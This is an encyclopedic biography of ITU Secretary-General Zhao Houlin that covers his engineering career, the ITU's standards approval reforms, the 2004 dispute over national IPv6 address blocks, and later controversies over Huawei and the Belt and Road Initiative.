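# Zhao Houlin: career from Chinese telecom engineer to ITU Secretary-General

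## How did an engineer in China's telecom ministry come to work at the ITU?

Zhao Houlin, born in Jiangsu province on 7 March 1950, is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) from 2015 to 2022. The ITU is the United Nations agency for radio spectrum, telecommunications standards and telecommunications development. Its documents put his given name first, as Houlin Zhao. He was the first Chinese national to head the organisation in its 150-year history, according to China Daily's *Individual Recipient of the 2024 World Internet Conference Distinguished Contribution Award* (2025). His main posts were:

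- 1975–1986: engineer, Designing Institute of China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications
- 1986–1998: staff member in the secretariat for the ITU's standards work
- 1999–2006: Director of the ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Bureau
- 2007–2014: Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU
- 2015–2022: Secretary-General of the ITU
- from November 2023: honorary chairman of the China Institute of Communications, a professional society

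### The ITU and its elected posts

The ITU has three sectors. One manages the radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and another helps developing countries build networks. The third, the Standardization Sector (ITU-T), produces the technical standards that let equipment from different makers and countries work together. These standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Each sector has its own secretariat, called a bureau. Zhao spent twenty years in ITU-T's bureau, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), and its predecessor.

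In January 2023, just after Zhao left office, the ITU had 193 member states and more than 900 other members, including companies, universities and regional organisations. The states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets policy and elects the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three bureaus. According to the ITU, the states vote by secret ballot, first for the Secretary-General, then for the deputy, then for the three directors at once, and a winner needs a majority. The Secretary-General coordinates the ITU's administration and use of resources. The deputy assists the Secretary-General and takes on tasks the Secretary-General assigns.

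According to the ITU, no other UN agency has had five senior officials elected in this way since 1992. A bureau director therefore owes the post to the member states, not the Secretary-General, and a staff engineer whose government backs him can compete for a top job without waiting for a superior to promote him.

Members make the decisions in the standards work, which the secretariat organises. An assembly of members approves a list of technical subjects, called Questions, and assigns them to study groups of experts, who draft the Recommendations. Many of these experts come from companies that have joined as Sector Members. In *A new vision for global standardization* (1999), Zhao credited those companies with the leading role in developing the texts, and described the bureau's task as "to coordinate and organize ITU-T's work".

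For example, when Czechoslovakia broke up in 1993, its two successor states needed new country codes for data transmission. Study Group 7, the group for data networks, had already written the framework for such codes in Recommendation X.121. Bureau staff then allocated the codes under that framework, and the members only had to take note, according to the ITU's official proceedings, *World Telecommunication Standardization Conference* (1993).

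### From Nanjing to Essex, 1975–1985

Nearly all the detail about Zhao's early career comes from biographies that the ITU published and CVs sent to its member states when he stood for election. These are close to self-descriptions. They are useful for dates and posts but describe his achievements favourably. The earliest is the career summary printed with Zhao's 1999 article in the ITU's magazine, and it is the best source where later versions differ.

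The People's Republic of China had only recently taken its place at the ITU when he started work. The government in Taiwan had held China's seat until 1972. In May and June of that year, the ITU's Administrative Council (now the Council) passed a resolution headed "Representation of China", which appears in the ITU's list of Council decisions. The Council, which has 48 member states, governs the ITU between Plenipotentiary Conferences. China has sat on it ever since, according to Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report on China's latest re-election.

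Zhao graduated in 1975 from the Nanjing Institute of Posts and Telecommunications, now a university, and joined the Designing Institute of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. There he was responsible for projects in telex (typed messages sent between teleprinters), data communication, other non-voice transmission, telephone switching and mobile networks. He came to specialise in the first three, which involve text and data rather than speech.

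Outside the institute, Zhao also attended the expert meetings that defined China's national network standards, and the ministry's departments for planning, capital construction and equipment maintenance often invited him as a visiting expert. These details come from a CV that China's mission in Geneva supplied, included in the ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau* (2001). Zhao also gave a paper at a national conference of the China Institute of Communications in 1981. He was a special adviser to the newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications* for its column "Telecommunication in Foreign Countries", so he was probably following work abroad more closely than most ministry engineers.

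Zhao spent 1979–80 in Switzerland as a visiting scholar, soon after China resumed sending scholars abroad. His ITU biographies don't name the host institution or the subject. In 1982 and 1983 he took part in study group meetings of the International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee (CCITT), which wrote the ITU's telecommunications standards before ITU-T existed. The ITU (2007) describes him as a Chinese delegate at those meetings, which took place before he worked for the committee's secretariat.

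Zhao entered the University of Essex in Britain in 1984 and received a Master of Science degree in Telematics in 1985. The 1999 record lists the subject as Telematics, as does the Chinese-language CV in the ITU's *秘书长职位候选人* (2013), which translates the word as "remote information processing". Some later biographies, including MWC Shanghai's trade-show speaker profile *Houlin Zhao*, list it as Telecommunications.

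In the 1980s telematics meant services that joined computing to the telephone and data networks, mostly to move documents and information. The CCITT's standards of 1988, which fill the volumes of the ITU's *Blue Book* (1989), cover several of them:

- Teletex sent formatted text between office machines and was meant to improve on telex.
- Videotex let a user call up pages of information on a screen.
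- Facsimile, or fax, sent an image of a page.

Fax flourished for decades, while email and the web largely replaced teletex and videotex. But in 1985, an engineer with a telematics degree and ten years of work on telex and data networks was well placed to work on the part of the CCITT's programme that was growing.

Zhao also received a ministry prize for science and technology in 1985. The 1999 summary and the 2001 CV both call it a second prize, but the ITU's 2007 biography calls it only "a prize". The 1999 summary adds a separate engineering prize for his part in planning, designing and building major national networks. Neither text identifies the projects, so the awards are evidence of little beyond his standing within the ministry.

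### On the ITU staff, 1986–1998

In 1986 Zhao, who had attended CCITT meetings as a delegate for China, joined the committee's secretariat in Geneva, where he served all the members. His biographies do not say whether the ministry put him forward or he applied on his own, but he had relevant experience. Besides attending the meetings, he had worked on the technologies the committee was standardising and had studied in two European countries. He also came to work in English and French, both official languages of the ITU.

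The ITU created the CCITT in 1956 by merging its separate committees for telephony and telegraphy. Study groups met once or twice a year, and a plenary assembly approved their work every four years, according to *Changes in ITU document approval* in the trade magazine Lightwave. Printing and distributing the approved standards usually took another year. In 1988 the ITU introduced a faster route, the Resolution 2 procedure, so a text no longer had to wait for the next assembly. Lightwave put the new cycle at 18 months.

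The study groups in Zhao's field soon made heavy use of the fast procedure. In the four-year period that began in 1989, Study Group 7, for data networks, produced 95 new or revised Recommendations, 66 of them through the fast procedure. Study Group 8, for telematic terminals, produced 54, half of them through the same procedure. These counts come from the ITU's 1993 Helsinki proceedings, which also report that members had sent the two groups 1,369 contributions by June 1992, 909 of them in the last two months before a meeting. The groups' own meetings generated more than 3,200 temporary documents. The CCITT's specialised secretariat, which had to get papers to the right people in time, had fewer than fifty officials.

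Zhao supported both groups, though his biographies differ slightly on the dates. The 1999 summary lists him as counsellor, the staff member who looks after a study group, for Study Groups 7 and 8 "since 1993", while the 2001 CV lists both groups for his whole time on the staff. The difference may only reflect a change of name, because the groups became part of ITU-T in 1993. Later accounts also give him a higher rank. The 2007 biography lists him as "Engineer/Counsellor" for the entire period, but by 2014 the ITU was describing him as a senior staff member from 1986 onwards.

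Study Group 7 produced the X.400 standards for electronic mail and the X.500 standards for directories of users and systems. One of the X.500 standards, X.509, defines the digital certificates that web browsers still use to check that a site is genuine. Study Group 8 was responsible for T.30, the procedure two fax machines use to set up a call and agree how to send a page. Experts from governments and companies, not Zhao, drafted these standards, and the members approved them.

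The dispute over the fax standard T.30 shows how the role of staff differed from that of members. At the Helsinki conference of 1993, Japan and its co-sponsors opposed an annex that would let Group 3 fax, designed for ordinary telephone lines, run on the new digital network. They wanted Group 4, designed for digital lines, to be the only fax service there, and they objected that the two could not communicate directly and that charging would become a problem. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted the annex adopted, and their delegate regretted that long informal talks had produced no compromise. Staff could circulate the papers and find rooms for such talks, but the delegations had to settle the dispute.

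Zhao had more scope in dealing with other standards bodies. In 1989 he became the CCITT's coordinator with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Coordination was needed because the CCITT and JTC 1 were both working on open systems interconnection, a large set of rules for exchanging data between computers of different makes, and manufacturers could not follow two versions of the same rule.

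Study Group 7 had worked closely with ISO and IEC and had drafted a guide to their cooperation, but several of the X.500 texts it brought to Helsinki differed significantly from the ISO/IEC versions. Britain submitted a paper on the problem. J. S. Ryan of the United States, who chaired the committee dealing with it, said that ITU-T could not properly publish Recommendations that differed from the matching standards, and that the fast procedure could resolve the differences within months. The committee held back the affected texts and approved the rest of the group's Recommendations.

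Zhao's 2013 CV credits him with developing common texts for ITU-T and ISO/IEC standards. Given how the study groups worked, this probably means he arranged the process by which experts on both sides agreed on a single wording. The 1999 summary's claim that he "ensured that ITU-T's interests are safeguarded" in joint standards is closer to what a coordinator could do, but it too is the ITU's praise for its own newly elected director.

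In December 1992, while Zhao was doing this work, an extra Plenipotentiary Conference in Geneva accepted a reform plan that created the ITU's three sectors. The plan turned the CCITT's secretariat into the TSB, headed by an elected director, according to the ITU's *Additional Plenipotentiary Conference (Geneva, 1992)*. The pressure for reform came largely from outside the ITU. Manufacturers had begun to form their own forums and alliances to write standards, and S. J. Halme, the Finnish chairman of the Helsinki conference, told delegates that many people found the ITU and the CCITT too slow. The Secretary-General, Pekka Tarjanne, called the conference's opening day, 1 March 1993, "the birthday of a new ITU".

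Zhao worked at the Helsinki conference, the CCITT's last plenary assembly in Melbourne in 1988, and the second standardization conference in Geneva in 1996. The 1999 summary lists him as "Secretary" to all three, which suggests he was in charge. The Helsinki proceedings show a smaller role. M. Malek Asghar was the senior counsellor responsible for the conference, and he and Zhao were the two secretaries to its committee on working methods. The 2001 CV describes Zhao as "secretary staff", which fits the proceedings better and is the safer description for the other two assemblies as well.

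The committee was still a useful posting. It dealt with how ITU-T should organise and approve its work, at a time when members were complaining about delay. Its chairman, W. Staudinger of Germany, had been appointed in 1988 to lead Study Group 8. From 1994 Zhao also represented the TSB on the board for appointments and promotions in grades G.1 to G.7, the ITU's support staff. By the late 1990s he knew the procedures, the study groups and the people in the bureau, and in 1998 the member states elected him director of the TSB.

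## What did he change as standardization director and deputy head?

The member states elected Zhao director of the TSB on 23 October 1998, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Minneapolis. It took three ballots. The ITU's magazine printed the counts beside the article that Zhao wrote on taking office:

| Candidate | First ballot | Second ballot | Third ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlin Zhao (China) | 65 | 75 | 97 |
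| Michel Feneyrol (France) | 42 | 55 | 51 |
| Bob Horton (Australia) | 25 | 20 | withdrew |
| Pierre-André Probst (Switzerland) | 19 | withdrew | – |
| Majority required | 76 | 76 | 75 |

Zhao fell one vote short of election in the second ballot. Horton then withdrew, and Zhao gained 22 votes while Feneyrol lost four. Most of Horton's supporters probably moved to Zhao.

Zhao ran on five priorities: better working methods, a stronger role for companies and developing countries, cooperation with other standards bodies, new financial arrangements and efficient management of the bureau. In *Mr Houlin Zhao, China*, his answers to a candidate questionnaire, he put speed and efficiency first. He did not think the new industry forums could replace the ITU, because each covered only a few subjects. He also argued that the top posts should rotate among countries to some degree, and presented his nomination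 by the Chinese government as a contribution to that.

### A faster way to approve standards

ITU's members were already trying to speed up standardization when they elected Zhao. On the day of the election, a conference committee discussed whether companies should have the right to adopt technical standards on an equal footing with governments, according to ITU's *Mr Houlin Zhao of China elected Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau* (1998). The draft excluded standards with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on numbering plans and tariffs. Some delegates worried that this exception could cover almost all of ITU's work or none of it, and the committee reached no agreement that day.

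Two years later the members adopted a procedure along these lines. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which met in Montreal from 27 September to 6 October 2000, approved the Alternative Approval Process (AAP) for Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications. The rest still go through the traditional process, which includes formal consultation of governments. ITU's *Standards approval* describes the steps of the AAP:

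1. A study group or one of its working parties decides that a draft is mature and gives its "consent".
2. The TSB director posts the draft online for a "last call" of four weeks. If members send nothing beyond editorial corrections, the Recommendation is approved.
3. If members send other comments, the study group's chairman consults the TSB and has the experts concerned revise the text.
4. The revised text goes online for an "additional review" of three weeks. If no one comments, it is approved.
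5. If comments remain, the draft goes to the next study group meeting. The chairman can also send it there straight after the last call, when there is too little time for a revision and a second review.

Zhao had to put the AAP into practice. In a circular he signed, dated 30 November 2000, the ITU (2000) told members that the director would announce the start and result of each stage, in principle every two weeks. He asked every member to set up a dedicated e-mail address for each study group by 15 January 2001 and to disclose, before a draft's approval date, any patents that might cover it. The procedure gave him no power to approve a text himself. In his 2006 candidate CV, Zhao said he had "successfully implemented" the AAP, which is a fair description.

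The ITU estimates that the change cut the time needed to approve and publish a standard by 80 to 90 per cent. It says the average was about four years until the mid-1990s and two years until 1997, and then fell to two months. Those figures imply a larger cut, of 92 per cent from the two-year average or 96 per cent from the four-year one.

Approval times just before the AAP were shorter. William Gardner (2002), in *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, put the typical time between 1996 and 2000 at nine months. Gardner worked for a fibre-optics company and held a post in one of ITU-T's working parties. He wrote that the AAP could reduce the time from consent to approval to as little as ten weeks, which is about 75 per cent less than nine months.

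His figures for 2001, the first year of operation, are a little better than that. Members approved more than 100 Recommendations through the AAP, 59 per cent of them in less than eight weeks and 78 per cent in less than twelve. The typical text therefore took under eight weeks, roughly 80 per cent less than before. This supports the ITU's lower figure for a typical standard, but not the 90 per cent figure.

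Most of the reduction in approval time since the 1980s came before Zhao took office. The four-year wait for an assembly had ended in 1988, and approval usually took nine months by the time he became director. These figures exclude the time experts spend writing a draft before they consent to it. Still, by 2002 more than 90 per cent of new Recommendations went through the AAP, including those for high-capacity optical networks.

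The CV also lists initiatives that were more clearly Zhao's own. He held consultations with industry members at Martigny, Switzerland, in 2000 and 2001, invited rival standards forums to informal summits in 2001 and 2003, and brought together chief technical officers in 2003. The CV includes a 2004 focus group on next-generation networks, which were to carry telephone, mobile and broadcast services over Internet technology. He probably had the most freedom in calling meetings, since a director can do that without a vote of the members.

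Member states re-elected him in Marrakesh on 2 October 2002 with 144 of 149 ballots (ITU News, *The Marrakesh Conference*, 2002). He told them that he was pleased with the progress on his five priorities but that major challenges remained. One was funding, as governments reduced their pledged contributions during the conference and opened a further gap of more than 21 million Swiss francs in the 2004–2007 budget.

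### The proposal for national Internet addresses

The largest dispute of Zhao's time as director came in his second term and concerned Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the Internet. IPv4, the version then in general use, has about 4.3 billion addresses. Its successor, IPv6, has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

NAv6's *A Study on the IPv6 Address Allocation and Distribution Methods* (2009), from a Malaysian research centre, describes how addresses reach users. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) gives large blocks to the regional Internet registries, which are non-governmental. The registries allocate smaller blocks to network operators, who assign addresses to their customers. Governments can take part in the registries' policy meetings, but neither they nor the ITU have special authority there.

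Many governments wanted to discuss this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The ITU Council instructed Zhao to submit a paper to its working group on the summit. He posted a draft, "ITU and Internet Governance", for comment on 21 October 2004, and the ITU (2004) informed members in a circular.

It covered much more than addresses. Zhao also suggested that the ITU could keep the authoritative list of country-code domains, such as .cn or .fr, for countries that asked it to, according to Wortfeld's German blog post *Die ITU-Position zu Internet Governance*. But a short passage about IPv6 caused the trouble.

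Zhao wrote there that early users of the Internet had obtained far more IPv4 addresses than later ones. He acknowledged that the registries had dealt with the problem, but some developing countries were still worried about it, and he wanted to avoid similar complaints about IPv6. He proposed "to reserve a block of IPv6 addresses for allocation by authorities of countries". Each country would receive a free block to manage, and users could choose between an address from the country and one from a regional or international body. The text survives in an exchange among network operators that includes DeLong's *Opinions of recent ITU Comments on the Management of IP Addresses* (2004).

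There was ample room for such a reserve. Zhao did not specify a size, but Owen DeLong wrote on another mailing list that giving each country a "/24" might not be a bad idea. That message is DeLong (2004), in *NRO Response to ITU Comments on the Management of Internet Protocol*. The number after the slash is the count of leading bits that all addresses in a block share, so a smaller number means a larger block:

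- A /24 fixes 24 of the 128 bits and leaves 104 free, which gives 2<sup>104</sup> addresses, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>.
- A /16 fixes 16 bits. It holds 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, blocks of size /24, enough for the ITU's 189 member states of the time with 67 left over.
- One /16 is 1/2<sup>16</sup>, or 1/65,536, of all IPv6 space.

IANA currently allocates ordinary addresses from only an eighth of the space, and a /16 is one part in 8,192 of that eighth. Large countries might have run short with a /24, depending on how generously they handed out addresses, but they could have received more, so the objections had to rest on something other than scarcity.

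### The registries' objections and Zhao's reply

The four registries of the time answered through their joint body, the Number Resource Organization, which described the plan as a new system "based solely on national authorities" and asked the ITU to reconsider it (NRO, 2004). Their main objection was about routing. Large routers keep a table of address blocks and where to send traffic for each. A provider whose customers all fall within one block needs only one entry, so the registries hand out addresses so as to keep the table short. Zhao had left the size of the table for later discussion, if his idea was well received.

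The registries also rejected the comparison with telephone numbers, which are divided by country. They argued that IP addresses have no nationality and that users rarely see them. They also said that national control could lead to stockpiling, and that competition between suppliers would undermine the coordination the network depends on. Governments that wanted a role could already have one, since several countries had national registries within the regional system, some with public-sector involvement.

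The registries were less convincing on IPv4. They wrote that enough addresses were available to everyone "for many years to come", but IANA handed out its last free IPv4 blocks in February 2011.

In *Houlin Zhao's Response to NRO Statement*, Zhao (2004) objected that the NRO had misread him. He had proposed reserving one block of IPv6 addresses, not handing over the whole space, and his text expressly kept the regional registries as an alternative. He called his idea "one of many systems" and wrote that he would never propose national authorities as the only source of addresses. He thought the idea might help with sovereignty but conceded that it was unproven and might fail. He also pointed out that telephone numbering has global ranges, such as international freephone numbers, as well as national ones.

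Zhao was right about the wording. At least one network operator, Iljitsch van Beijnum, noticed at the time that the registries' summary was "not exactly what it says", and NRO's *History of IPv6 Distribution* still repeats the mistake, describing the proposal as based solely on national authorities. But the correction did not answer all the registries' objections, because they had also argued against competition between two sources of addresses, which Zhao did propose.

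Geoff Huston of APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, made the fuller case the next spring. Huston (2005), in *Possible Responses to the ITU-T Proposal Regarding IPv6 Address Distribution*, described the plan correctly as a set of national registries competing with the regional ones, and still found serious problems:

- An international company might have to deal with up to 200 sources of addresses, each with its own conditions.
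- Some governments might attach rules on how people use national addresses, which routers could not easily enforce.
- Registries competing for customers would relax their rules, and countries would hoard addresses or sell them. Even the IPv6 pool could run out early.
- Governments might put national interests ahead of a single working network.
- Plans to secure routing against false announcements needed trustworthy registries at the top, and not every state could be relied on to run one.

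The fear of exhaustion is the weakest of these. Giving each country a fixed block would have limited the number of addresses it could waste, though Zhao had not set the block's size. Routing was the harder problem. The NAv6 study later claimed that the number of routing-table entries would be the same with or without national registries. That is plausible for a provider in one country, which needs a block from one source or the other, but less so for a company that has to collect blocks in thirty countries.

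Any national authority would also have faced a practical limit, because addresses work only if other networks agree to carry traffic to them. DeLong asked whether operators would do so for countries that were large sources of spam and viruses. ITU Recommendations are voluntary, so neither Zhao nor the members could have ordered operators to carry the traffic.

### What became of the proposal

The ITU did not become an address registry. According to the ITU, the Council's working group met in December 2004 and asked for a factual paper on existing activities and another on options for the future. Tech Monitor reported that the group's members also rejected a submission by Yoshio Utsumi, the Secretary-General. He wanted the ITU to press for a narrow definition of Internet governance, limited to the functions of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names and addresses.

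Zhao was more cautious when he spoke for the ITU at the summit's preparatory meetings. In his *Speech on Internet Governance* (February 2005), he called it a "widespread myth" that the ITU had little to do with the Internet's success. He credited its broadband standards with bringing fast access to more than 100 million new users. He proposed that governments cooperate on broad policy while companies continued the technical and commercial work, and he did not mention national address blocks.

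At the third preparatory meeting, later that year, he mentioned IPv6 only in connection with a workshop the ITU had held in June. In *Remarks delivered at the Sub-Committee A session* (2005), Zhao described the ITU as a partnership of 189 countries and about 700 companies and other bodies, and admitted that it had to work harder to include civil society.

He was blunter in an interview with Declan McCullagh of the technology news site CNET. Polly (2005), in *pointer to interview with Houlin Zhao*, sent extracts to an ICANN advisory committee. Zhao said he did not consider ICANN an enemy and had himself signed the paper making the ITU a founding member of one of its supporting organisations. But he rejected the view that the Internet had flourished because governments left it alone. He argued that a government opposed to Internet service could prevent it, and he expected governments' role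 to grow.

The Tunis summit in November 2005 created the Internet Governance Forum for discussion and left the registries in charge of addresses. Utsumi would not treat the matter as closed. McCarthy reports in *ITU refuses to accept net governance agreement* that he told the final press conference the Internet would become more regional, which would bring work to the ITU.

The idea remained under discussion after Zhao's time as director. After many developing countries asked for the TSB to become an additional registry, the NAv6 study of 2009 developed a model in which the ITU would obtain addresses from IANA and pass them to country registries, and called it "absolutely viable". In the Asia-Pacific region, a proposal to APNIC would have reserved a /16 for India and similar blocks for the other countries, according to CircleID. APNIC would still have supplied the addresses, but a /16 is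 256 times the size of the /24 that DeLong had suggested.

Neither plan replaced the existing system for distributing addresses. IANA still allocates them to the regional registries, which pass them on to network operators. There are now five registries, following the addition of one for Africa. RIPE NCC's *IPv6 Address Allocation and Assignment Policy*, which sets the rules for the registry for Europe and the Middle East, came out of discussions among three of the regional communities.

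### Was he a Chinese government official?

Some of the criticism concerned Zhao's background. A 2005 CNET article called him "a former government official in China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications". *UNITED NATION'S ITU WANTS A SAY IN INTERNET GOVERNANCE... HELL NO!* (Moon, 2005), a blog post that reproduces part of the article, went further, connecting his role at the ITU with Chinese control of the Internet.

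The description is imprecise. Zhao worked for the ministry as an engineer in its design institute, and he had left in 1986. CNET did not call him a senior official, and nothing in his record would support that. The passage also omits his twelve years on the ITU staff before he became director in 1999. His nomination by the Chinese government was a better reason to ask about its influence than his earlier ministry job, and the question became more pressing after he took charge of the whole organisation.

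### Deputy Secretary-General, 2007–2014

Zhao had served two terms as director when he stood for Deputy Secretary-General at the Antalya conference in Turkey. The member states elected him on 10 November 2006 in a single ballot, in which he needed 78 votes. He won 93, against 34 for Carlos Sanchez of Spain and 28 for Ayhan Beydogan of Turkey, according to ITU News' *Highlights from the Antalya Plenipotentiary Conference* (2006). The Register (2006) mistakenly reported 98 votes for Zhao, since the ITU News figures add up to 155, the number of ballots on the ITU's results page (2006), which records no abstentions or invalid votes.

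The new Secretary-General was Hamadoun Touré of Mali, who had led the ITU's development bureau while Zhao led the TSB. Zhao's new post had a wider scope than his old one but less independence, because he worked on what Touré assigned, so his decisions in these years are hard to separate from Touré's.

Zhao and Touré seem to have worked together well. Both stood unopposed for re-election in Guadalajara, Mexico, in October 2010. Zhao received 155 votes and Touré 151, according to the ITU (2010). Zhao thanked Touré, the Secretary-General, for his full confidence and promised to maintain what he called an excellent working relationship. In 2014 the ITU, which Zhao was helping to run, wrote that he had "charted a steady course" as deputy.

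At the Guadalajara conference, the member states also opened the ITU further to universities. Resolution 169 admitted universities and their research institutes to the work of all three sectors, in a separate category with lower fees than companies paid. As with the AAP, the members decided on the change, and the secretariat that Zhao helped manage had to carry it out.

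## What did he do as Secretary-General, and did he favour China?

Zhao took office on 1 January 2015 and served two four-year terms, the maximum. He ran unopposed both times. He won 152 votes from 156 ballot papers in Busan, South Korea, on 23 October 2014 (ITU, 2014), and 176 from 178 in Dubai on 1 November 2018 (ITU, 2018).

Those totals were normal for a sole candidate, while contested posts were much closer. The figures below come from the full Busan results, ITU (2014), and from New (2018), in *UN International Telecommunication Union Re-Elects Leadership For Another Four Years*:

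| Year | Post | Winner | Candidates | Winner's votes | States voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Secretary-General | Houlin Zhao | 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 2014 | Deputy Secretary-General | Malcolm Johnson | 5 | 104 (fourth ballot) | 168 |
| 2014 | Director, Radiocommunication Bureau | François Rancy | 1 | 166 | 166 |
| 2018 | Secretary-General | Houlin Zhao | 1 | 176 | 178 |
| 2018 | Deputy Secretary-General | Malcolm Johnson | 2 | 113 | 178 |
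| 2018 | Director, Telecommunication Development Bureau | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | 3 | 95 | 179 |

The four extra ballot papers in 2014 were probably blank or invalid, since the ITU counted only 152 states as voting.

In an ITU interview, *Houlin Zhao, Secretary-General elect, International Telecommunication Union* (2014), Zhao attributed the lack of a rival to a "marvellous family spirit" among the members and their general satisfaction with the ITU's direction and management. In *Acceptance Speech*, Zhao (2014) also thanked China for presenting his candidature and the Chinese friends who had promoted it for two years. By then he had spent sixteen years in elected posts, so a challenger would have had to overcome both his long record and his campaign's early start. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) found it unsurprising that a Chinese national with a long ITU career ran the organisation, given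 China's huge investment in telecommunications.

When Zhao was elected, TelecomTV's *The ITU elects its new Secretary General* predicted "inevitable allegations" that he would bring the ITU too close to the Chinese government's views, and reported that American organisations were already muttering about it.

### His aims and their results

In the 2014 interview, Zhao said he wanted to increase the ITU's university members from just over 60 to more than 200 by the end of his first term. He set no targets for his other aims, which included bringing in small firms, especially those of young entrepreneurs in developing countries, and connecting more people to the Internet. More than half the world was then offline.

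It is unclear whether he reached 200 universities, because the ITU usually counts them together with companies and other organisations. That total was over 900 in January 2020, according to SubTel Forum's *7 Questions With Houlin Zhao* (2020), and still over 900 when he left. When Zhao was asked for his most important achievement in ITU News Magazine's *Houlin Zhao, Candidate for the post of ITU Secretary-General* (2018), a few months before his own deadline, he did not mention universities. At Dubai in 2018, the member states passed Resolution 209 to encourage small firms to take part in the ITU's work. The ITU could affect membership more directly than any other part of his programme, because its members set the fees and its staff did the recruiting.

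Internet use grew a great deal. The ITU estimated that about 5.3 billion people, or two-thirds of the world, were online in 2022, and 2.7 billion were not. The ITU helped by coordinating radio frequencies, publishing standards and advising regulators, but operators and governments paid for the networks. The pandemic also contributed by moving schools, shops and offices online.

The ITU did not have the money to connect many people itself. Its budget for 2022 and 2023 totalled 325 million Swiss francs, of which more than 86 per cent went to staff costs, according to *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* by Schaefer and Pletka (2022), two American critics of Zhao. That left less than 23 million francs a year for everything else, or under one centime for each person still offline. Donors could fund extra projects, so Zhao spent much of his time trying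 to persuade governments and banks to invest.

In 2018 he named this kind of work as his main achievement. He said his suggestions had led to the first meetings of ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) from the BRICS emerging economies in 2015, the G7 in 2016 and the G20 in 2017. He also said the Council had approved his two draft budgets without the usual long discussion. His campaign slogan that year was "Four Is": infrastructure, investment, innovation and inclusiveness.

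### AI for Good

Zhao treated artificial intelligence as part of the ITU's ordinary technical work. In the 2018 interview he listed it among the organisation's main tasks, alongside 5G, cloud computing and satellite communications. Telephone companies were starting to use machine learning to run their networks, and in late 2017 ITU-T set up a working group on machine learning for future networks, including 5G.

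The ITU organised the first AI for Good summit, held in Geneva in June 2017, with other UN agencies and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology. The AI for Good website lists Zhao as a speaker on 7 June 2017 and at the 2019 summit. In 2021 and 2022 he also spoke at online sessions on health, climate science and manufacturing.

The summits did not produce standards themselves, and neither had the industry meetings Zhao called as standards director, but related working groups did technical work. In July 2018, for example, the ITU and the World Health Organization set up a group on AI for health, which worked on methods for testing medical AI systems.

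Zhao was generally optimistic about technology. He told ITU News Magazine that the ITU had "demonstrated its leadership within the UN system" on new technologies such as AI, and that ICTs were "rarely part of the problem" and usually contributed to a solution. When he opened a policy forum in 2021, he spoke of emerging technologies "that show so much promise for all humanity". These were campaign and ceremonial remarks, and they offer little guidance on what the ITU should do about AI's risks.

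### The duty of impartiality

When he took office, Zhao swore the oath required of ITU officials, promising to act "with the interest of the Union only in view" and not to seek or accept instructions from any government. *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another U.N. Organization* (Schaefer, Cheng and Kitchen, 2020), an article by researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, quotes the oath. Article 27 of the ITU Constitution contains the same ban on instructions.

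Schaefer and colleagues accused Zhao of breaking his oath by championing Beijing's priorities. They offered no evidence that anyone in the Chinese government had told him what to do. Their case depends on his public statements and on whether he made them in the interest of the ITU or of China.

### Huawei and 5G security

In 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, saying that China could use it for espionage. On 5 April Zhao told reporters in Geneva that "up to now there is no proof so far" (Miles, 2019, *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence*, Reuters). He wanted Huawei to have an equal chance to bid for contracts and thought it unfair to blacklist it without evidence.

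Zhao took the same position in The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*, but added that Huawei "has to follow all security standards". He also said that countries had their own rules for checking equipment and could switch manufacturers if they didn't like one.

Critics have since made his remarks sound harsher than they were. Schaefer and colleagues wrote that Zhao had dismissed American concerns as a "loser's attitude", but Miles's report attributed those words to Huawei, which was describing Washington.

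Their main argument, which does not depend on that quotation, was that Chinese law can require Huawei to give the government access to data, even data collected abroad. A country choosing a 5G supplier has to consider what the company might be required to do in the future, so a lack of proof of past spying does not settle whether Huawei is safe to use. The ITU was also unlikely to find such proof, because it writes standards and does not search manufacturers' equipment for spying tools. Zhao noted that nobody had brought a proposal on 5G security to the ITU's security study group, whose members included an official from the US Department of Homeland Security and one from the Chinese company ZTE, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to present its evidence there.

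In his defence, Zhao had a reason to speak that had nothing to do with China. He told The National that a delegation had informed him the week before that it would not go ahead with 5G because of the security issue. The ITU was about to settle the radio frequencies for 5G, and its head wanted countries to use the technology. Equal treatment of suppliers is also a normal principle for a standards body. Even so, he was defending a company from his own country in a dispute between two member states. He could have said only that the ITU does not assess suppliers.

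### The Belt and Road Initiative

Zhao was even warmer about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for financing and building infrastructure abroad. In his first year, he said the ITU hoped to use its "special advantage" in cooperating with the initiative, according to China Daily's *Top official says ITU can help in digital Silk Road* (2015). Shortly before the first Belt and Road Forum in May 2017, he told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, "We are proud of the Belt and Road Initiative raised by China" (Zhang, *ITU Chief*, 2017).

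At the forum the ITU signed an agreement with China to help other countries strengthen their networks. Two years later, in the China Daily interview *ITU vows to join hands with China*, Zhao said that the cooperation had led to training centres in Afghanistan, agricultural research programmes in the Asia-Pacific region and construction projects in Africa. He expected to sign another deal with the Export-Import Bank of China. He also called the initiative "an express train" that let other countries develop along with China.

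Zhao argued that many people without Internet access live in very poor areas, where private companies have little reason to build networks because they rarely earn back their cost. China had concentrated on transport, energy and water, but by 2019 it was giving communications as much attention. He hoped that other countries would follow China's lead and invest more.

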